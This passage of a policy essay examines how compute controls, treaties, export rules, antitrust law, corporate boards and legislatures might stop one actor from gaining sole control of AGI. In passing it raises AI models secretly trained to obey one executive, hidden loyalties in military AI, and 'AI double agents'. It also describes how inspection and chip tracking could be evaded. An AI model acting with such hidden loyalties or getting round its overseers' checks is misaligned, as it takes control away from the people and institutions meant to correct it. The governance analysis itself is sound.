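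A state could therefore run a secret project in a reserved part of a large commercial data centre, where the chips, chillers and power lines already have an innocent explanation. Satellite images would show the building but would not reveal the project. Amazon has run closed-off cloud services for American intelligence agencies since 2014, so a locked section and staff with security clearances would not be unusual. For a government with a big AI industry, using a commercial site is probably easier than hiding 100,000 chips in a mine.

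### Why informed people disagree

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even one needed very soon, if governments had the political will and the inspected countries gave some help. But they recommend tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", so their confidence doesn't depend much on what satellites can find.

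Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement between the United States and China, which Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The largest sites are the size of small cities, and investigators could trace most of the remaining chips through customer records at Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. The project expects that a rival using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

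Sceptics reply that a determined government could hide an effective computing cluster inside a steelworks, and that clever researchers have trained strong models on modest hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures give the sceptics some support. If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips went missing, those roughly 300,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

These views differ partly because people define success differently. A rival with 300,000 chips could train a dangerous model, but it would struggle to get ahead of everyone else, who would have more than 60 times as much hardware. If success means keeping a rival from getting ahead, 98.5% is reassuring. It is much less reassuring if the agreement itself holds back the open projects, because a cheat then has to beat only the agreed limit. Some of the danger would depend on how quickly the others could resume work after discovering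 the fraud.

The 98.5% is also a forecast of what two cooperating governments could do with full access to companies' records. Epoch AI, working from public information, has traced 78% of chips to an owner. Governments should do better, but American officials had good reason to look for smuggled chips and still may have missed hundreds of thousands.

Alexander accepts that this kind of agreement can't last forever. He writes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anybody could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks the two countries would have a few decades at most before this became pressing, and that they could cheaply slow the trend. Without such measures, it could happen much sooner. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a job that takes a month on 100,000 H100s today would take a month on about 140 in six years, and those would fit in two shipping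 containers.

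## Can control over chips keep one actor from getting AGI alone?

Most proposals for restraining AI developers start with chips, because moving 100,000 of them takes a fleet of lorries, whereas a developer's methods and model weights can leak.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the standard argument. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power. A government can stop someone from getting chips much more easily than it can stop them from getting data, algorithms or finished models. Computing power is also easy to count. Only a few companies carry out the key steps in making the chips, so a few governments can influence who gets them.

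Whoever controls the chips can therefore see who is building what, which the paper calls "visibility", and influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom, which it calls "allocation". Allocation can spread power out or concentrate it, depending on who gets the chips.

### Holding rivals back or holding everyone back

People often confuse two ways governments can use chips to restrain AI: denial, which keeps chips from outsiders, and a ceiling, which limits everyone, including the leading developer.

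Suppose the leader has 100,000 H100s and its rival has 50,000, and both start a training run of 10^26 FLOP on the same day. At the speeds assumed earlier, the leader finishes in one month and the rival in two, so the lead is one month. If export controls halve the rival's chips, it needs four months and the lead grows to three. If a ceiling instead forbids anyone to train beyond 10^26 FLOP, the rival still finishes a month later, but the leader can't use that month to start a bigger run. The leader still has twice as many chips for running copies of its model, and it may have better methods.

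Denying a country chips can prevent sole control if that country would otherwise take the lead. On nonplus's estimates, an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies is one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. But denial doesn't constrain a leading actor at home, and it may lengthen that actor's lead. Scher and Thiergart note that the world might not need an international agreement if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, because the US government could then control frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while. That is a coherent plan for safety, but it would put a single government in charge of frontier AI.

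### American export controls in late 2026

The main controls on AI chips today are American, and they all work by denying others access to chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it still bans exports of Nvidia's two best generations, Blackwell and Rubin. The official reason is security, but The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) notes that the policy also lets the top American labs keep their global lead.

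The government loosened the rules in January. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales of Nvidia's older H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

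Under the January rule, the seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau must also be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. This limit restricts only China, and it rises whenever Americans buy more. A similar limit could restrain a leading developer, for example by forbidding any developer to use more than twice as much compute as the next largest, but the rule's stated aim is to maintain American superiority.

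A bigger gap was that the controls restricted where chips went, not who used them. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that a chip could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates such remote rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

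The Commerce Department announced a rule against this on 16 November. A seller now needs a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds used above, 750 H100s would take about 11 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The threshold applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a company might try to stay under it by renting a little computing power from each of many unconnected data centres.

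The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but it exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. According to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, the exemption covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop diversion to China, but it also helps the companies that already own most of the world's AI chips buy more.

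Congress was close to going further. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. None of the bills was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over export rules. The Match Act would have the United States press allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips and, after a period of negotiation, impose controls on foreign companies. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

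### Smuggling and location checks

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. That would be about 2.1 million H100s if the figure covers only the chips' own power, or about a million if it includes servers and networking. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including chips it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but this estimate could be off by a factor of ten. If these figures are comparable, smuggled chips could make up anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of China's AI compute. That range is far too wide to show whether denying China chips is working.

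Court cases suggest that public trade records reveal only a little of this smuggling. In March, American prosecutors charged three men over servers worth about $2.5 billion that an intermediary had bought in 2024 and 2025, alleging that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. By contrast, Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that C4ADS found $13.4 million worth of suspicious shipments in trade data covering several years. The defendants allegedly fooled auditors by moving identification labels onto replica servers. They have not been convicted, but the allegation is a good reason not to rely on inspectors who only count boxes and read labels.

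A chip can instead prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how to use this to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area.

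A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be near a server in Kuala Lumpur. But someone who extracted the chip's key could put it in another device in Malaysia and send the real chip to China. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, and think chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

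Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, about half a percent of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia has given no start date or penalties, and only the two newest chip generations can confirm cryptographically that they are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

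Even perfect tracking of exported chips would tell a government nothing about whether a company at home was getting too far ahead.

### A complete system, from factory to shutdown

A ceiling needs more than export licences because it has to cover the leader's own chips. Combined, the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would have officials register every new AI chip when it is made and track it through testing, packaging and installation. Officials would presume that any transfer outside the system is forbidden, and they would halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor.

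Chips already in use are harder to track because nobody registered most of them when they were new. Their owners have to declare them and move them to approved sites. Intelligence agencies and police then look for any chips that owners haven't declared.

Inspectors at the approved sites check how the chips are being used. If they can't tell whether some chips are being used against the rules, they can have those chips switched off and keep checking that they stay off. In the worst case, they can shut down the whole site. Gathering the chips into a few buildings makes shutdowns easier, since the operator can cut the power to thousands of them from one place.

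Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be technically sufficient today, at least for new chips and declared sites. But they deliberately leave out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which seem likely to be bigger. Although an engineer can easily switch off a data centre, an inspector would find it much harder to get one switched off if its owner doesn't obey the inspector's government.

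### What inspectors could check at a declared site

Inspectors would probably rely on compute accounting. The operator keeps a log of every job, and the inspectors check that the jobs are real and that they account for nearly all the computing the site could have done. The remainder is the most that could have gone to secret work.

Computation that inspectors can't account for adds up. At the speed used earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s performs about 10^25 FLOP in a month. If inspectors can account for 97% of that, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a month is missing. At that rate, hidden work would take about 27 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only a little over three months to reach 10^24. A lower ceiling therefore requires more precise accounting. An operator could also declare inefficient work and use the spare capacity for something else, so inspectors need to know how fast the declared work should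 run.

Inspectors could check the log by re-running samples of the declared work. If 1% of the entries were false, re-running 300 entries chosen at random would expose at least one false entry about 95% of the time. But operators won't put their code and data on a rival's computers, so the inspectors need a data centre that both sides trust. They also need to allow for chips giving slightly different results when repeating the same calculation. Operators might still design fake code and data that pass the partial re-run.

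Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections between the chips within a group of, say, 128, but very slow connections to everything outside the group. The chips could still answer questions in text, since a thousand-word answer takes only a few kilobytes. But to train a model with 405 billion parameters across many groups, the groups would usually have to exchange updates many times, and each full set takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit would have to get tighter over time.

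The table also draws on the survey of verification methods by Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

| Check | What inspectors would do | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Count the chips and make sure none leave | Usable now | Needs access to sensitive buildings, and does not show what the chips compute |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The device could leak secrets or miss disguised work |
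| Power and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips did and compare it with the log | Needs development, though existing sensors may do | Different jobs can look alike |
| Re-running samples | Repeat parts of the declared work on trusted computers | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Fake work may be designed to pass |
| Limits on outside connections | Slow the traffic between groups of chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology | Better training methods may get round it |
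| Functions built into chips | Have each chip record its own activity securely | Some security features are already common, but using them for this is unsolved | Nobody may trust the manufacturer, and old chips may need replacing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ask staff, protect them and reward those who report violations | Usable now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |

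A stopgap for older chips is a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it talks to. In November 2024, when nobody had built such a device, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

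Experts disagree about how soon any of this could support an agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules about computing in data centres if they adopted them today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term because they think inspectors with good physical access could make up for missing technology.

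This is mostly a disagreement about what governments would tolerate. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover that work too. Governments would then refuse to give foreign inspectors unlimited access. The optimists would have a much better case if the agreement covered only commercial data centres, but a government could then hide a project among the exempt military ones.

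### A draft treaty with a ceiling

In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, partly modelled on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, who all work at MIRI, drafted a more detailed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want it mainly because of the risk that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, rather than the risk that somebody would control it alone.

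The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough to forbid training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speeds used earlier, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. The low limit therefore leaves some margin for better methods and for people who combine several small clusters.

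The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The coalition would also restrict research that advances AI towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) or makes the agreement harder to verify, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Against countries that refused to join, it could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans. It could also "disrupt ASI development if needed", a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage.

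If the agreement worked, it would prevent sole control of AGI because nobody would have AGI. But the world would also give up whatever good AGI might have done. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge this drawback, and also that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

A ban on new training would also preserve the differences between existing models. If a company had finished an unusually strong model the week before the ban, no rival could legally train one to match it. The company's lead would last as long as the treaty, unless the parties made it share the model or stop using it. The draft suggests offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which would help, but whoever granted that access would still be in a strong position. A treaty meant to prevent sole control would therefore need to start before one developer was far ahead, or include rules about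 models that were already trained.

### Why a ceiling might not hold

A ceiling, like any other compute threshold, gets weaker as methods improve. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, in a little over four years a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could produce what takes 10^26 today. The Executive Council would have to keep lowering the limit or stop people from finding better methods. The draft includes measures to slow research for this reason, but ideas are harder to control than chips because inspectors can't count them or store them in a warehouse. Requiring officials to interview researchers about their work is also far more intrusive than having them count machines.

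Koopmanschap and Barten note that a lower limit would also make the registry and inspections more expensive, but they expect hidden sites to become a problem first. Secret chip factories could eventually become feasible too.

A second supply chain could also weaken the registry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants to sell to China, has long warned that export controls encourage Chinese companies to build competing chips. Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. That is the company's own promise, and its output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. But if China could make enough good chips of its own, inspectors at TSMC would see only part of the world's supply, and a global ceiling would depend entirely on China's consent.

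Companies and governments have good reasons to resist inspections. A device that can see the traffic between chips might let someone copy a model worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have examined, which would analyse the data on site and keep it confidential. The devices would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. These protections are sensible, but they are all still proposals, and spy agencies will want to break them more as models improve.

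The hardest requirement is that both the United States and China take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so a ceiling without China could give it the lead that Americans fear. A ceiling without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI chips. Even if both countries stopped, Scher and colleagues think another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the rules were enforced elsewhere. They acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not exist.

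Denying China chips may make that political will harder to find. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. But export controls also keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to a ceiling, and they give the United States something to trade. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how customers used their chips, the United States could replace some of its blanket bans with conditions. China might accept inspectors in exchange for Blackwell chips, though its leaders would have to believe that the next president wouldn't withdraw the offer.

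### Who holds the off-switch

A registry of the world's AI chips would be very useful for preventing sole control. It would show how much compute each developer had and whether one was pulling ahead, which no existing law does. But whoever ran it would know every competitor's capacity and perhaps its plans. If the same office could also switch chips off, it could decide who was allowed to build AGI, and could end up with something close to sole control itself.

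Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia avoided part of this problem by giving Fleet Intelligence no way to disable a chip, so customers would not fear a hidden kill switch. But a system that can only monitor chips depends on someone else to stop a breach. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches.

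The usual answer is to divide the authority. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any monitoring device that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. An agreement could also put the registry, the inspectors and those who decide penalties in separate organisations, so no single director could both invent an accusation and act on it.

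Sharing control of a shutdown command is harder with only two powers, such as the United States and China. Each could cripple the other's AI industry if it could use the command alone, and each could shield its own violations if both had to agree. On a five-member council where any three can act, no country could do either by itself. Scher and colleagues, however, want as few parties as possible to have to approve changes so that the agreement can respond quickly, which conflicts with keeping anyone from capturing the council.

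Whether chips stop or keep running by default also matters, because the members may not agree. Some proposals would make chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. If every member must approve each licence, any one of them can shut down a data centre by refusing. If chips instead keep running until the members vote to stop them, whoever is breaking the rules can keep using their chips during a deadlock.

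The same problem exists inside one government. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put the cloud company Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips and denies wrongdoing. Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote that month's export rule themselves. The AI Overwatch Act would spread authority more widely within the United States by giving Congress more control over such decisions, but it would give no say to anyone outside the country.

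Dividing the votes also has limited value if one government controls the building that houses the chips. A council can withhold a licence only from chips designed to need one. To stop any other chips, someone has to enter the building and cut the power, and the guards will probably work for the host government.

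## Which laws and institutions could bind the actor that is ahead?

A government can restrain a company on its territory without controlling any chips. It can sue the company, fine it, search its offices or stop buying its products. Restraining a government is much harder because most of the people who enforce the law work for it. This gap is serious because, by nonplus's estimates, the most likely routes to sole control involve a head of government.

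### What a monopoly case has to prove

To win a monopoly case in the United States, the government must prove that a company has monopoly power in a particular market and that it won or kept that power by shutting out rivals. A company that dominates because its product is better, or because of luck, has broken no law. Courts usually look for a market share well above half. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or so was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough.

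A developer that alone had an AGI might not meet either condition. If it used the AGI only for its own research, it would sell nothing and have no share of any market. If it had got ahead through better research, it would have won fairly. European law is stricter because it forbids a dominant company from abusing its position even if it earned that position fairly. But the European Commission still has to identify the market the company dominates.

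Monopoly cases are also very slow.

| Case | Began | First ruling that the company broke the law | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States against IBM | January 1969 | None | The government dropped the case in January 1982 |
| United States against AT&T | November 1974 | None | AT&T settled in January 1982 and split up in 1984 |
| United States against Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | An appeals court overturned an order to split the company, and a judge approved a settlement in November 2002 |
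| European Union against Google (shopping searches) | November 2010 | June 2017 | The EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine in September 2024 |
| United States against Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024 | In September 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some search data but let it keep its Chrome browser |

The Microsoft case was the quickest to reach a ruling, at almost two years. A three-month lead would be over long before the trial began. Judges can temporarily halt a company's conduct within weeks, but only if the government already has strong evidence, which it probably wouldn't have about a secret internal model.

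Competition law works faster on mergers. American companies have to notify the authorities of a large merger and then wait, usually for 30 days, during which the authorities can sue to stop it. This could keep the leading developer from buying its closest rival, which is probably the best use of competition law against sole control. Merger review does less about the investments and cloud contracts that tie Microsoft to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to Anthropic. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law, began studying how those deals affect competition.

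The FTC's 2026 investigation is about risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency wants to know whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). The inquiry began in the summer. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, but by early November it had not announced a date for the testimony or any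 formal action against anyone.

The FTC could use these powers to catch a company that had lied to the public about its models, but they don't make it illegal to be far ahead. According to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, a senior FTC official said that the agency was not telling the companies to stop and that nothing in the inquiry should get in the way of America's race to superintelligence.

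### Directors and trustees

A company's own board can act much faster than a court. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in a day in November 2023, but he was back within five days because so many staff had threatened to leave.

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and a safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. But when the arrangement began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing themselves.

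Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside investors could not take over the company by buying shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

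Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Under the company's prospectus, it also has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to misuse an AGI, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with people who would.

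Anthropic's trust can bind the company only if it fills its board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, before the share filing. The trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but one of those seats had been empty since May. Its three directors could therefore only tie with the other three, and the chief executive would break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's governing agreement was not public, and loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. One provision directly helps prevent sole control by requiring Anthropic to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to anyone else, which gives the directors a chance to object.

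Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may put a social purpose ahead of profit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this leaves Anthropic wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come if pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

AI could also make dismissing a chief executive less effective. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned because the company needed its staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. A company whose AI did most of the work would need its staff less, but the directors would need the AI to obey the new chief executive. If the old one still controlled the passwords, or the models had been secretly trained to obey him, the dismissal might have little effect.

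### Sharing access and publishing weights

A law could give other people the same AI the leader has, without controlling the leader's decisions. Ajeya Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. In Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. These parties might include a legislature's research staff, outside auditors and allied governments.

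Governments have forced companies to share technology before. In 1956 AT&T settled a monopoly case by agreeing to license its existing patents, most of them for free. But that case took seven years, so a duty to share AI would have to be in law before anyone got far ahead. The European AI Act and the AI laws of California and New York contain no such duty.

A sharing duty would also have to cover compute. If a company ran a million copies of its model and a parliamentary office could afford only a hundred, the company would still have far more power, even though both had the same model. The company could also comply in name only, by offering a slow service or a version without the most useful abilities.

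Publishing the weights prevents some of these tricks, because the company can't later slow the model down, monitor its users or cut them off. If a law required every developer to publish a model's weights within six months of first using it internally, a rival with enough chips would never be more than about six months behind. But if AI progress became ten times faster, six months would be worth 75 points on Epoch AI's index, twice the gap in the earlier example of a three-month lead. The owners of the biggest data centres would also gain most from the weights, since they could run the most copies.

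Releasing a model's weights makes misuse easier. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove much of that training. The developer also cannot recall a released model that turns out to be good at designing viruses. Misuse is already a real concern, because GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks against the Firefox browser. Sharing an AGI with a dozen institutions that watch one another would greatly reduce this risk and still deny the developer exclusive access. But someone would have to choose the institutions, and a government that chose alone could pick ones friendly to it.

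Dean Ball takes a middle position. He thinks people need broad access to AI and control over the tools they use, but he warns that decentralisation does not solve every problem, including the danger from AI agents that act without permission.

### What could bind a government

Legislatures control government spending. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wanted a robot army would have to keep asking Congress for money. Congress could attach conditions, such as requiring inspectors to test the robots first. It would need people who understood the systems to use this power well, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as in the executive.

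Courts can stop unlawful programmes, but somebody has to bring a case, which is difficult if the programme is secret. A government could therefore do a lot with a secret AGI before a court stopped it. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that they had been watched. Edward Snowden's leaks began a little over three months later, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that a programme he had exposed, the bulk collection of telephone records, was unlawful. By then the government had been running it for about nine years under secret court orders.

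Buying from several independent suppliers is a simpler safeguard, because no single company could then disable or take over all of a state's AI. But it isn't enough by itself. Suppose an army bought a third of its robots from each of three companies, and one company had built in a secret loyalty. The plotters would control a third of the force, and Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Its paper therefore also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The suppliers also would not be independent in practice if all three had built their systems on the same company's model.

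The most direct protection would be AI that refused unlawful orders. Human soldiers must already refuse plainly illegal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Lawmakers could copy this standard and require military AI to refuse to arrest legislators or fire on peaceful crowds. Armies would reasonably resist a broader rule, since a robot that stopped to consider every doubtful order could get people killed.

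Whoever trains the AI has to make it follow such a law, and there are many ways to weaken the law in doing so. The AI might accept any order that came with a memo from a government lawyer, or it might have a hidden exception for the president. The law would be much more effective if inspectors who did not answer to the president could test the system and examine its training data.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

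In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense each tried to limit what the other could do with AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to back down over his concern that the military might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security and labelled it a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

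Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different legal rules. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising it, and had no good basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on the second rule. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company, which builds restrictions into Claude, would use this ability to stop Claude from doing work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of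 Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

The department and Anthropic both had reasonable fears. A company that can make its AI refuse to spy on citizens can also make it refuse to defend the country, or make it obey the company's chief executive. The department's fear is close to Cotra's scenario of AI double agents, and Anthropic's is close to the case of a head of state who commands AI that never refuses an order.

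The dispute also shows that two of the safeguards conflict. If a state buys from several suppliers, it can replace any company that refuses an order with one that complies. If it depends on a single supplier, that company's refusal is much more powerful, but the company may itself be close to sole control. A law requiring every supplier to refuse unlawful orders would therefore make such refusals far more reliable. Under the September ruling, a company that adds its own restrictions risks losing its military business.

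Neither court moved quickly. The department had begun removing Claude from its systems earlier in the year, and Anthropic waited about seven months for the appeals court's decision.

### A president and a company on the same side

In that dispute, each side could at least watch the other. But if a head of government and the leading AI company worked together, many of the usual safeguards would depend on one of the parties they were meant to restrain. The table shows how well the main remedies from Forethought's paper would work in this case.

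| Remedy | Who would normally enforce it | What happens if the president and the company are allies |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to refuse to help with coups | The company, under pressure from government | The company can retrain the AI, unless its staff object |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | Outside auditors, with the government's support | The company can shut the auditors out, and the president won't insist |
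| Security measures that bind even senior executives | The company's security staff | Holds until the chief executive replaces the staff |
| Share capabilities with independent parties | The company or a regulator | Holds for models already shared, if the others can run them without the company |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers | The defence ministry and the legislature | The president can favour his ally, though cancelling every other contract would attract attention |
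| Limit how much military AI one person can direct | The legislature and the armed forces | Works only if the systems themselves require several people's approval |
| Give the legislature its own technical experts | The legislature | Neither ally can abolish it alone, but both can withhold information |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but they take some comfort that nobody can unilaterally remove certain others, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight. This is a good answer to a chief executive or president acting alone, but a poor one here, because the company can rewrite its terms and the president can call off the government's inspectors.

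Remedies hold up best when they have already given resources to people outside the alliance. A legislature that has its own copy of a recent model, and the chips to run it, doesn't need the president's permission to ask it what he is planning. A legal right to request a copy later protects it less. Rival companies, the courts and the states also remain as checks. California's attorney general does not work for the president and is already suing OpenAI, though Congress could pass a law that overrides the state's rules.

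The researchers also argue that leaders may think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. If so, even imperfect safeguards could help, because a plan that needs the cooperation of forty people is much riskier than one that needs four. The safeguards have to be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that concentrated AI power often comes under legal scrutiny only after the important design decisions have been made. It proposes checks and balances between the people, the state, companies and AI systems, counted as a fourth power. It's hard to see AI as a separate check in this case, since the allies would control it.

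### The White House Accord

The United States has adopted a much weaker agreement than these proposals. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will read the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

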